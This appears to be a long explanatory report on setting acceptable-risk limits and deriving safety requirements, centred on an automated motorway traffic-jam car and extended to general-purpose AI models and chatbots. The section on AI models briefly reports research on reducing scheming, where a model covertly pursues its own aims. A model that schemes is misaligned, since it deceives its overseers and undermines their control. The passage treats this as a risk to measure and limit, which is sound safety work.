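| Traditional critical systems, from Bloomfield and Rushby | Environment, system requirements, hazard analysis | Safety requirements, the fourth of eight steps |
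| Functional safety assessment, from the National Academies | Hazard analysis comes first | No separate step |

BMW's engineers put the criterion in the product definition because the later safety steps build on it. ISO 21448 starts from a system engineers have already specified. They identify its hazardous behaviours and drop those that people can generally control or that cause no harm. For the rest, they define acceptance criteria, then look for weaknesses in the system that could trigger these behaviours. If they have to modify the system, they return to the specification and begin again.

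Setting risk limits before identifying hazards and setting them afterward conflict less than they seem to, because the limits apply to different things. BMW's criterion limits injuries from the whole system, so engineers can set it before they know the hazards. In Betschinske and colleagues' model of ISO 21448, each hazardous behaviour has its own criterion, so engineers must identify the behaviour first.

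However, setting only a separate criterion for each behaviour is risky. The traffic-jam car can cause a rear-end collision by braking for nothing and being hit by the van behind it, or by braking too late and hitting the car in front. If engineers allow each behaviour to cause as many rear-end collisions as human drivers do, the car can meet both criteria and still cause twice as many in total as human drivers. Setting a limit on the total number of rear-end collisions first prevents this.

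The National Academies' eight steps begin with hazard analysis, risk assessment and the development of safeguards, followed by safety requirements. The chapter mentions safe outcomes "within a defined safety tolerance", but no step makes anyone responsible for defining it. A team following the list could reach the fourth step, where it has to specify performance and reliability, before noticing that nobody had chosen a limit. For a system with a known use, it makes sense to set the overall limit at the same time as the domain, then analyse the hazards, and then set limits for individual behaviours.

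### Models with no fixed use

This order depends on someone knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, may write a poem for one person, correct hospital software for another and answer a chemistry question for a third. Its developer can't say who will face the risk, under which conditions, or whether to measure it per hour, per conversation or per user. Khlaaf argues that without a defined operating envelope, the number of possible applications makes a model's risk intractable to evaluate. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion. The model's developer can't easily describe the environment, analyse hazards or write safety requirements, so the companies that build applications have to do this work.

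Developers of the most advanced models therefore mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the developer has to take specified precautions. For example, a developer might decide to tighten security and restrict access before releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The developer can test for this ability in advance, but has no record of past attacks from which to calculate a death rate.

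Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply these thresholds differently. In the 2025 frameworks they cite, Meta used thresholds mainly to trigger decisions such as not releasing a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI used them to trigger particular safety and security standards. The companies may have changed these details since then.

A capability threshold satisfies part of the argument for an early boundary, because the developer announces it before testing the model, but it is not a limit on residual risk. Feakins and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels with safety integrity levels. However, engineers choose an integrity level by assessing a risk and working out how much they must reduce it, while developers choose an AI level by assessing what the model can do.

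The most basic consequence of using capability in place of risk, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that precautions lose their connection to harm, which makes them difficult to justify or calibrate. Two models may score the same on a test of hacking skill, but the expected damage is very different if one is available to 500 vetted security researchers and the other to 100 million people. The score also leaves out how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in a capability test at all.

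Developers also often leave out safety margins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin to cover uncertainties, such as the chance that testers missed some of what the model can do or that users will later find a way around its safeguards. And developers tend to judge each risk separately, with no stated rule for deciding whether the combined risk from cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation is acceptable.

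The baseline can also shift. Many developers assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with something else, such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight releases, even though every model passed its comparison. GAMAB also compares a new system with an existing one, but it does not allow the new system to be riskier. An absolute limit would reveal the trend under either rule.

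Feakins and colleagues also criticize the timing of safety arguments for advanced models, which they find mostly justify releasing a finished model and pay less attention to decisions during training. They compare models to aircraft, which are safe because of engineering choices throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer may accept what remains as residual risk. But unless the developer has already set a limit on the harm that scheming may cause, nobody can tell whether 1% is low enough.

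To restore the connection to harm, Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that selects a typical scenario, divides it into steps, estimates each step without AI, and then uses test results to estimate how much AI changes it. Criminals who attack small firms with ransomware, for example, can use AI to collect e-mail addresses, write malicious code and compose convincing messages. If 5% of 1,000 attempts a year succeed and each success costs the victim €200,000, the annual damage is €10 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to €32 million. A developer or an authority could set a limit on such an increase, which is €22 million here, before the model is trained.

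These figures are invented, and for rare catastrophes even the researchers would have to rely heavily on expert opinion. An uncertain estimate is still useful for comparing precautions, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a model meets a strict limit. For now, capability thresholds seem a reasonable stopgap for such risks, provided developers explain what harm each threshold is meant to prevent and how likely they think that harm is.

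### Once the model is part of a product

A boundary becomes possible again when a company builds the model into a product with a defined use. Khlaaf proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, so that developers and auditors can assess hazards against a specific set of operating conditions. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes acceptable failure rates for four classes of use: critical decisions, customer service, internal productivity and experiments. These are limits on failures, so a company would still have to work out how often a failure leads to harm.

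Bajaj cites Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. An airline with a similar chatbot could declare that, in any year, no more than one in 10,000 passengers who ask it about fares shall lose money because of a wrong answer. If human staff mislead three in 10,000, this limit uses the same safety factor as the traffic-jam car. If 500,000 passengers asked about fares in a year, the limit would allow 50 of them to lose money. The airline could then decide, before design, whether the chatbot may answer freely or must quote from a database of fare rules.

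The airline would also have to look for errors actively, because a passenger who never discovers a mistake won't complain about it. Bajaj examined 36 AI incidents that public sources could confirm, and found that monitoring had failed to flag 53% of them, though the sample is small and public incidents are not typical of all failures. The model's supplier may also change the model without telling the airline, and the error rate measured last month would then no longer apply.

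Product boundaries leave two gaps. The first is misuse outside the product. The airline chatbot's boundary doesn't cover someone who asks the underlying model directly for help with a weapon, so the model's developer still needs its own limits on misuse. The second is the total risk across products. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. If 10,000 products use the same model and each is allowed one serious injury in a hundred years, together they are allowed 100 a year. A single flaw in the model could also cause many of those injuries at once. No individual product developer can limit that total, so the model's developer or a public authority would have to do it.

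## From the boundary to safety requirements

The boundary permits 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour, which is the human rate divided by a safety factor of 3. To design the braking function, engineers have to convert this limit into a permitted rate of braking errors. Most braking errors injure nobody, because the road behind is empty or the next driver reacts in time, so the car may make them more often than the boundary permits injuries.

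### The ISO 21448 formula

An annex to ISO 21448 contains a formula for this step, which Betschinske and colleagues explain term by term. After a hazardous behaviour, three more things have to go wrong before anybody suffers the harm in question. The circumstances must make harm possible, nobody must manage to avert the accident, and the injury must be severe enough to count. If A is the allowed rate of harm and R the allowed rate of the behaviour, then

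A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

P(E) is the probability of *exposure*, which means that harm is possible in the circumstances in which the behaviour occurs. P(C) is the probability that the situation is then beyond control, and P(S) is the probability that the loss of control leads to an injury of the given severity. Rearranging the formula gives the limit on the behaviour:

R = A / (P(E) × P(C) × P(S))

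Needless hard braking shows the effect of the division. Suppose the developers allot it 10% of the boundary as its *risk budget*, which is 5 × 10⁻⁹ severe or fatal injuries per hour. Suppose also that a vehicle is close behind in half of the cases, its driver fails to stop in one in ten of those, and one in 100 of the resulting collisions severely injures or kills somebody. The car may then brake needlessly 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If the developers had treated every needless braking as a severe injury, the limit would have been once in 200 million hours, which is 2,000 times as strict.

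For the inputs, Werling and colleagues use recorded driving from customers' cars to estimate how often a situation arises, simulations or simple approximations for how often it ends in a collision, and accident statistics and simulated crashes for how often a collision injures somebody. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in AI-based driving systems, describes a common way to estimate severity. Engineers calculate how much the collision changes the vehicle's velocity and look up the injuries that such changes have caused in past crashes.

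### Short events and continuous operation

The car can brake needlessly at any moment, but it can fail to brake for a person only when a person is there. Werling and colleagues therefore start from the traffic situation and use two versions of the calculation.

Some situations arise suddenly and demand a reaction, such as when somebody steps into the lane. For these, engineers multiply the number of situations per hour by the probability that the car behaves hazardously in one of them:

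injuries per hour = situations per hour × p(behaviour) × p(collision) × p(injury)

Other situations last for a long time, and the car can make a mistake at any point. Following a truck is an example, because the car may brake too weakly or even accelerate. Here engineers take the share of driving time that the car spends in the situation and multiply it by the hourly rate of mistakes during that time:

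injuries per hour = share of time × mistakes per hour × p(collision) × p(injury)

The first version leads to a limit per encounter and the second to a limit per hour. For example, a car might spend 80% of its driving time close behind another vehicle. If half of its braking mistakes there lead to a collision, and one in 100 of those collisions causes a severe or fatal injury, a budget of 5 × 10⁻⁹ such injuries per hour of driving allows 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ braking mistakes per hour of following, or one every 800,000 hours of following.

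### The requirement for a person in the lane

For the person who gets out of a stranded vehicle, engineers need the version for short events. All the figures here are illustrative. Failing to brake for a person in the lane receives 10% of the boundary, again 5 × 10⁻⁹ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The car meets somebody in its lane 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. If it fails to brake in time, it hits the person in half of the cases, because some people jump out of the way, and half of those it hits suffer a severe or fatal injury. The highest permitted probability of failure is

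5 × 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁴

Braking may therefore fail in at most one encounter in 5,000. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 100 hours a year would have 1,000 encounters a year. At this maximum failure rate, braking would fail once every five years, and one person would be severely injured or killed every twenty years.

The permitted failure rate depends heavily on the inputs. If people stood in the lane once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, braking would be allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 50,000. Errors in several inputs multiply. If the true encounter rate could be three times higher or lower than estimated, and each of the two probabilities could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 1, the permitted failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 400.

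Betschinske and colleagues point out that the ISO 21448 formula doesn't include confidence levels for its terms, and think adding them would strengthen the argument. For example, if the encounter rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour comes from ten encounters in 100,000 recorded hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. An engineer who planned for that higher rate would permit a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about half the probability permitted at the original rate.

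The engineers must also repeat the calculation for each level of injury, because the declaration sets three limits. Suppose every collision with a person causes at least a light injury and one in fifty is fatal. Using 10% of each limit, the limit for light or worse injuries would permit a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the limit for fatal injuries would permit 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The limit for severe or worse injuries is the strictest, so the permitted probability remains 2 × 10⁻⁴. If one collision in ten were fatal, the limit for fatal injuries would become the strictest, and the permitted probability would fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

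### Accept, change or require

Engineers can ask whether they need a requirement before writing one. Werling and colleagues describe three responses to a hazard: accept the risk, change the product, or require the car to behave safely.

They would accept the risk of a falling tree, so they write no requirement for it. Their example assumes one reported case on German motorways in ten years, which they cautiously raise to one every five years. The car always follows another vehicle, so a tree can harm it only by falling into the gap between the two. They estimate that this happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and always hits the tree, and one collision in ten severely injures somebody, the risk of severe injury is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 1.2% of the boundary.

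The risk to the person in the lane is too high to accept on the same terms. A car that never braked for people would severely injure or kill 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ people per hour, 500 times the limit for all hazards combined. Werling and colleagues also rule out this response for continuous driving, because such situations make up too much of the car's operating time.

ISO 21448 makes it harder to exclude a rare hazard such as the tree, because its first screening considers only harm and controllability, not how rare the situation is. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze and colleagues criticise this omission and want the standard to justify it. Their objection is reasonable, because if the screening ignores rarity, a team has to define an acceptance criterion for the tree just as it does for a pedestrian.

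Changing the product is often the most effective response. Werling and colleagues imagine a version of the car that can change lanes by itself. They derive the permitted rate of dangerous lane changes from a risk budget, suppose that this rate looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, and drop the function. The team then has to repeat the hazard analysis, because the change can remove some hazards and create others. A change can also relax a requirement. If a lower speed cap reduced the probability of severe or fatal injury in the pedestrian example from 0.5 to 0.1, braking would be allowed to fail in one encounter in 1,000 instead of one in 5,000.

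If neither response is enough, engineers write a safety requirement for the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues consider a stopped car that juts into the lane. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to react. This happens about once in 50 hours. Without a reaction the car always collides, and one such collision in ten is fatal, so the risk without safeguards is 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail in only 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these situations, or one in two million. They conclude that a design this reliable needs redundancy and require the system to avoid a collision with a partially blocking vehicle.

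The corresponding requirement for the person in the lane could read:

> In motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, the car shall brake in time for a person in its lane. It may fail to do so in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, whatever the cause.

The developers also need the limit on needless braking, 10⁻⁵ per hour. A team that had only the first requirement could meet it by making the car brake at every shadow that might be an obstacle, which would endanger the drivers behind.

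### Safety integrity levels

A figure such as 2 × 10⁻⁴ is useful for testing how well the car detects people but is of little direct use to a programmer. Werling and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted method for proving software reliability statistically. Engineers therefore choose stricter development methods where failure would be more dangerous, as they do in aviation. A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how strict those methods should be.

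IEC 61508 links these levels to permitted failure rates. The standard uses probabilities for safety functions that a system needs less than about once a year, and hourly rates for those that it needs more often or continuously:

| Level | Failures per demand, rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
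| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A car that drives itself for 100 hours a year meets a person in its lane about once a century, so the column for rare use applies. In that column, a permitted failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to SIL 3. Anyone who disagrees can trace the level back to the boundary, the budget and the encounter rate, and dispute the number they think is wrong.

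ISO 26262 assigns automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from a table, without calculating a permitted failure rate. Engineers classify each hazardous event by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), then look up the ASIL. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) reproduces the table. If none of the classes is zero, the sum of the three class numbers determines the level. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

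For the person in the lane, severity is S3 because the collision can kill, and controllability is C3 because the driver is reading e-mail. Most drivers meet the situation less than once a year, which suggests E1. These classes add up to 7, which gives ASIL A, the lowest of the four levels, although the same requirement reaches SIL 3, the second-highest level, in IEC 61508. For the blocked lane, the permitted failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but Werling and colleagues classify it as S3, E2 and C3, which gives only ASIL B.

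The two scales are not interchangeable, so Werling and colleagues keep both. An ASIL of B doesn't mean that the blocked lane is a minor hazard, and a team that knew only the ASIL wouldn't know that the car is allowed to fail once in two million situations. The ASIL determines how carefully engineers develop the hardware and software to avoid faults, and the acceptable failure rate becomes the target for the statistical analysis of performance insufficiencies.

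Analysts also have some discretion over exposure classes. The standard's controllability class covers only people's reactions, so Werling and colleagues suggest accounting for other mitigating factors by defining the scenario more narrowly, which can lower its exposure class. This is legitimate where a factor actually prevents collisions. However, an analyst could also split one common situation into twenty rare ones and give each a lower ASIL, even though the car would be just as dangerous as before. A calculation with explicit rates would show that the total risk had not changed, because the twenty rates would still add up to the original one.

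### The Risk Management Core

Salem and colleagues want carmakers to state the risk at each step instead of relying on measures that have worked for older vehicles. Their *Risk Management Core* is a cycle of three activities:

1. In *risk analysis*, engineers record hazards in a log, look for scenarios in which each hazard could hurt somebody, and estimate the risk both without and with safety measures.
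2. In *risk evaluation*, they assign each risk to the acceptance criterion that applies to it and compare the two.
3. In *risk treatment*, they write safety goals for any excess and choose measures to meet them.

Each safety goal states both how much the measures must reduce the risk and how dependably they must work. Salem and colleagues take this distinction from IEC 61508 and find that ISO 26262 merges the two in the ASIL. The distinction matters because the risk that remains is the sum of three risks. Emergency braking that works perfectly would still not save somebody who steps out too close to the car. Real emergency braking will also sometimes fail to act, and sometimes brake when it shouldn't.

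Engineers go through the cycle at least twice. The first time, they ask whether the car could hurt somebody while doing exactly what its specification describes. The second time, they look at deviations from the specification. The combined risk must stay below the limit.

Salem and colleagues illustrate the first round with an automated van at a zebra crossing in Berlin. The specification makes the van stop if a pedestrian is near the crossing. If someone walks into the road some distance before the crossing, the rule isn't triggered, so the van drives on and hits them without violating its specification. A fleet of 1,000 vans drives 8 million hours in a year and kills one person, a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. They base the rate for human drivers on one pedestrian killed at a Berlin crossing in six years and about 360 million hours of driving a year, which gives 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths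 per hour. The vans' rate is about 270 times as high, so a new measure would have to prevent more than 99.6% of these deaths to match human drivers.

The fleet's figures are invented, and a human rate based on a single death is very uncertain. But the true human average is unlikely to be more than five or six times that rate, and even then the vans would be almost 50 times too dangerous. The example is less convincing at the last step, where Salem and colleagues require the van to detect pedestrians' intention to cross "reliably", because a developer can't test for that. The word could be replaced with a permitted miss rate, using mostly what is already in the calculation.

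### Hazards missing from the list

All of these methods convert a limit on harm into limits on behaviours that somebody has thought of. If the team divides the whole boundary among the hazards on its list, any hazard it discovers later will push the total over the limit. The team could reserve, say, 20% of the boundary for hazards it has missed, which would be 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour. But it can't calculate whether that is enough, because it doesn't know what those hazards are.

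Warg and colleagues claim that their risk norm lets developers show that the list of safety goals is complete. Because their incident types leave nothing out, every injury falls under one of the goals, whatever the car did to cause it. This is an advantage over a list of behaviours, which can always prove too short. Engineers still have to search for dangerous scenarios, because a team can set a goal of not hitting pedestrians at low speed without ever considering a child on a scooter behind a stopped van. ISO 21448 therefore also calls for evidence about unknown scenarios, and Betschinske and colleagues list exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests as ways to gather it.

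### Behaviours that add up

The ISO 21448 formula covers one behaviour at a time, but several behaviours can lead to the same harm, as with the two kinds of rear-end collision described earlier. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice sheets on a truck's roof. An automated car may follow too closely because it can't see the ice well enough, and the ice then falls on it. It may also see the ice fall, swerve badly and be hit anyway. One allowance for injuries from ice has to cover both behaviours.

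Putze and colleagues replace the formula with a sum. For every known chain of events, engineers multiply the probability of the triggering condition T (ice on the truck), of the behaviour B (following too closely), of the hazardous event E (the ice falls) and of the harm H:

P(H) ≤ sum over all chains of P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

The sum is an upper bound because it counts an accident twice if the accident belongs to two chains. This errs on the side of safety, but a team with many overlapping chains may set stricter requirements than necessary. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole vehicle, combining exposure, crash probability and consequences across every scenario in the operational design domain.

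The new formula also corrects a subtler error in the ISO 21448 version, which treats the probability of a severe injury as depending only on the loss of control, and not on what the car did or where. Putze and colleagues make each probability depend on all earlier events in the chain.

This can matter a lot for the pedestrian requirement. Suppose half of the encounters happen at low speed, where braking fails in 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ of cases and 20% of collisions cause a severe or fatal injury. The other half happen at higher speed, where braking fails in 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ of cases and 80% of collisions cause such an injury. The actual rate is then 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ severe or fatal injuries per hour, almost 50% over the budget, because most failures occur at the higher speed, where collisions are more dangerous. The car would still seem to stay within its budget if we multiplied the averages, which are the same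 as in the original calculation. Braking fails in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters on average, and the plain average of the two injury probabilities is 50%.

Werling and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas share this weakness. They recommend using cautious estimates, building a more detailed model, or splitting the scenario into smaller ones. Krook and colleagues similarly calculate a separate permitted probability of impact for each combination of injury limit and exposure level. In the traffic jam, a separate limit for higher speeds would reveal the problem.

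### Probabilities that the system changes

ISO 21448's worked example assumes that engineers know the probabilities of exposure, loss of control and severity from field data. Putze and colleagues object that an automated car influences all three. For example, a car that works only in traffic jams, or one whose route planner prefers motorways, spends more of its time behind trucks than an ordinary car does. Data from ordinary traffic would therefore understate how often ice falling from trucks endangers it.

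The encounter rate for people in the lane has the same problem. Human drivers who see a stranded vehicle far ahead often move to another lane. The traffic-jam system stays in its lane, so it may pass closer to stranded vehicles and more often meet people who have got out of them. If it met them three times as often as human drivers do, the permitted failure probability would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 7 × 10⁻⁵. People who know the car is automated may also behave differently around it, for example by stepping out because they believe it will always stop.

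Putze and colleagues conclude that engineers have to validate every probability for the particular system, or at least justify using a figure from elsewhere. At the start of a project, engineers can't measure how the car will affect traffic because it doesn't exist yet. They can begin with data from human drivers, add a margin, and correct the inputs once prototypes are on the road. The margin can be smaller for emergency braking in an ordinary car, since a person still chooses the route, lane and speed.

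### Choosing the shares

The 10% share of the boundary given to failing to brake for a person does not follow from the formulas. A 20% share would allow the car to fail in one encounter in 2,500, and a 1% share in one in 50,000. Werling and colleagues reserve a provisional budget for each hazard at the start, then move parts of it between scenarios as they learn how well the system performs. Their figure for the blocked lane, 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, would use almost a third of the running example's fatal limit.

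Dividing the risk budget equally would be simple but would waste effort on hazards that are rare or easy to control. To meet the total at the lowest cost, a company would give larger shares to the hazards that are most expensive to reduce. Suppose it costs €1 million to halve the injuries from needless braking and €20 million to halve those from missed pedestrians. If both hazards start with equal shares, the company saves €19 million by halving the injuries from needless braking instead and leaving the larger share of the risk budget for missed pedestrians.

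Shifting budgets is less suspect than raising the boundary after a failed test, because the total number of injuries stays the same, but it changes who gets hurt. In the earlier hypothetical case, human drivers severely injured or killed two pedestrians per billion hours, while a 10% share of the boundary allows the automated car five. Giving pedestrians the same safety factor as everyone else would reduce their budget to 0.67 per billion hours, and braking could then fail in no more than one in 37,500 encounters.

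The developers could avoid this by setting a separate limit on the risk to people on foot before they divide up the rest. Engineers could then move the remaining risk budget between hazards as their estimates improve, but they could not save money on sensors by exposing someone who has just got out of a stranded car to more risk than the limit allows.

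## Dividing the allowed risk among components

The limit for the whole car is that it fails to brake in time for a person in its lane in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. Separate teams develop its sensors, decision software and brakes, so each team needs its own limit. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO 21448 suggests dividing the vehicle's limit among its components but is vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive guidance on AI, assumes that the limit has already been divided.

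### A fault tree for the person in the lane

A *fault tree* is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the component failures that can cause it. Any one failure under an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while the failures under an AND gate must all happen together. If failures are rare and independent, engineers add their probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate.

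In the traffic jam, the unwanted event is that the car does not brake in time. Three failures sit under an OR gate: perception does not report the person, the decision software receives the report but does not request braking, or the brakes respond too late or too weakly. Their probabilities may add up to no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴. The perception branch divides into the combinations of sensors that have to miss the person. If either of two sensors could trigger the brakes, both would have to miss, so the two misses sit under an AND gate. Two sensors that each miss one person in 100 would together miss one in 10,000.

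Needless braking has its own tree, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The same components appear in both trees, so a change that lowers one risk can raise the other. In Werling and colleagues' example of a stopped car that juts into the lane, the sensors report an obstacle only after several consistent readings. This wait causes most of the delay in braking, but without it the approaching car would brake for things that are not there.

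The tree also treats every component as either working or failed. Suppose the car travels at 60 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres before the person, it hits them at about 30 km/h. The fault tree counts this as a complete failure, although the car has lost half its speed. Werling and colleagues therefore use fault trees for early estimates and later replace them with Bayesian networks, which can represent a quantity such as detection distance as a range of values and link it to the factors that influence it.

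### Three ways to assign the shares

Suppose that, judging by earlier models, perception would fail in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, the decision software in 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the brakes in 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. The total is twice the limit. Suppose also that each halving of a component's failures costs €16 million for perception and €2 million for either of the others. The engineers could then divide the limit in three ways:

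| Rule | Perception | Decision software | Brakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.67 × 10⁻⁴ | €28 million |
| In proportion to achievable performance | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | €20 million |
| Lowest total cost | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ | €14 million |

As with hazards, equal shares are simple but wasteful, because they require perception to improve the most. The second rule requires every component to improve by the same factor, but a team can win a larger share by exaggerating how often its component fails. The third rule is the cheapest. If each halving of a component's failure rate costs the same as the last, the best shares are proportional to those costs, here 16 to 2 to 2. But engineers rarely know these costs at the start of a project, and the rule allows the decision software to fail only once in 50,000 encounters,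 a rate that is hard to demonstrate for software.

The example car uses the second rule, so perception receives half the limit, or 10⁻⁴. Half is the top of the range suggested by Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, who would give perception between a tenth and a half of the entire acceptable risk of death. They call for more research and public debate on the figure.

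Sometimes no division of the limit will work, and the design has to change. Werling and colleagues simulated their first design for the partly blocked lane and estimated 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all traffic-jam hazards together. The car's speed contributed most to the risk, and more precise brake control would have made little difference. They therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, rather than requiring better sensors.

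### Two sensors out of three

Most of the difficulty is in perception, which BMW's engineers address with redundancy. In Werling and colleagues' simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, respectively.

A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters may still miss somebody in the next thousand. The engineers therefore add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. This correction follows from a Bayesian calculation that begins by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The system fails if at least two sensors miss the same person:

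p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term corrects for encounters in which all three sensors miss, which the first three terms count three times. The resulting estimate is about one failure in 90,000 encounters, compared with one in 1,000 for the best single sensor. If the engineers had tested only the finished system, they would have needed about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

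The number of sensors that must agree is a compromise between missing people and braking needlessly. The table shows how often each of three equal sensors could be wrong if perception had to stay within its share of 10⁻⁴ and needless braking within 10⁻⁵ per hour. These figures apply if all errors are independent and a false alarm lasts one second.

| Sensors that must agree before the car braks | Misses allowed per sensor | False alarms allowed per sensor |
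|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 22 encounters | 1 in 300,000 hours |
| Two | 1 in 170 encounters | 1 in 13 hours |
| Three | 1 in 30,000 encounters | 3 or 4 per hour |

With two out of three, both columns are achievable. The figure of one miss in 170 encounters, or 5.8 × 10⁻³, comes from solving 3p² − 2p³ = 10⁻⁴. Gottschalk and colleagues demand extra confidence for each sensor so that the conclusion about all of them holds with 95% confidence. By their reasoning, about 700 encounters without a miss would be enough, compared with about 30,000 if perception were tested as a single unit.

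### Misses that the sensors share

These figures depend on the assumption that one sensor's misses have nothing to do with another's. Suppose instead that 5% of each sensor's misses are common to all three, perhaps because the person was hidden behind an open car door until the last moment. Reliability engineers call this a *beta-factor model*. Perception then fails with probability

0.05p + 3(0.95p)² − 2(0.95p)³

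For p = 5.8 × 10⁻³, common misses contribute 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ and coincidental ones 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the share. To bring the total back to 10⁻⁴, each sensor's miss rate has to fall to about 1.8 × 10⁻³, or one miss in 550 encounters. The specification for each sensor's learned detector has to start from this figure. At that rate, common misses cause about 90% of the remaining failures, so a fourth sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. If 20% of misses were common, each sensor could miss only one person in 2,000.

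The 5% figure is an assumption that is hard to check. Werling and colleagues name the beta-factor model as one option but note that engineers must estimate its parameters from very rare failures. If each sensor has a miss rate of 1.8 × 10⁻³ and 5% of those misses are common to all three, a common miss occurs about once in 11,000 encounters, so a test with 1,000 encounters would probably contain none. Showing with 95% confidence that common misses are no more frequent than this would take about 33,000 encounters, slightly more than testing perception as a whole. Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if engineers have other reasons to believe that the sensors fail independently.

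The model may also have the wrong form. If 5% of each sensor's misses were shared with just one other sensor, any of the three possible pairs could still defeat the vote. Perception would then fail in about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, even though the measured share of common misses was the same. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of multi-component systems, warns that a certificate based on a fitted model of dependence can be wrong and that more data does not correct it. In one of its examples, dependence raises the failure probability of a redundant group by only about 10%, to 0.37. The effect is far larger for failures as rare as those in the traffic jam, because as misses become rarer, the chance that independent misses coincide falls much faster than the chance of a common miss.

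*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that when failures tend to occur together, the chance that all of them occur is at least as high as if they were independent, while the chance that any of them occurs is no higher. Perception, decision software and brakes sit under an OR gate, where any one failure is enough, so adding their failure probabilities should give a cautious estimate of the combined risk.

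However, the theorem applies to components that either work or fail. Werling and colleagues mention that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Suppose rain cuts the distance at which the car detects a person from 30 metres to 22, and reduces braking from 7 to 5 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance from 20 metres to 28. The car can stop in time with either change alone. With both, it hits the person at about 27 km/h, although neither the sensors nor the brakes have failed by their own standards. The example car is not meant to drive in rain, but its rain detector can fail to detect rain.

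### Why learned detectors fail together

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that data essentially determines the behaviour of a learned component. Two teams that train separate networks on similar images will therefore have the same gaps, so they have less reason to hope for different mistakes than teams that write separate programs. If neither team's images include a person crouching beside a wheel, or if both teams follow a labeling rule that leaves out people half hidden by a door, different network designs will not make up for the omission.

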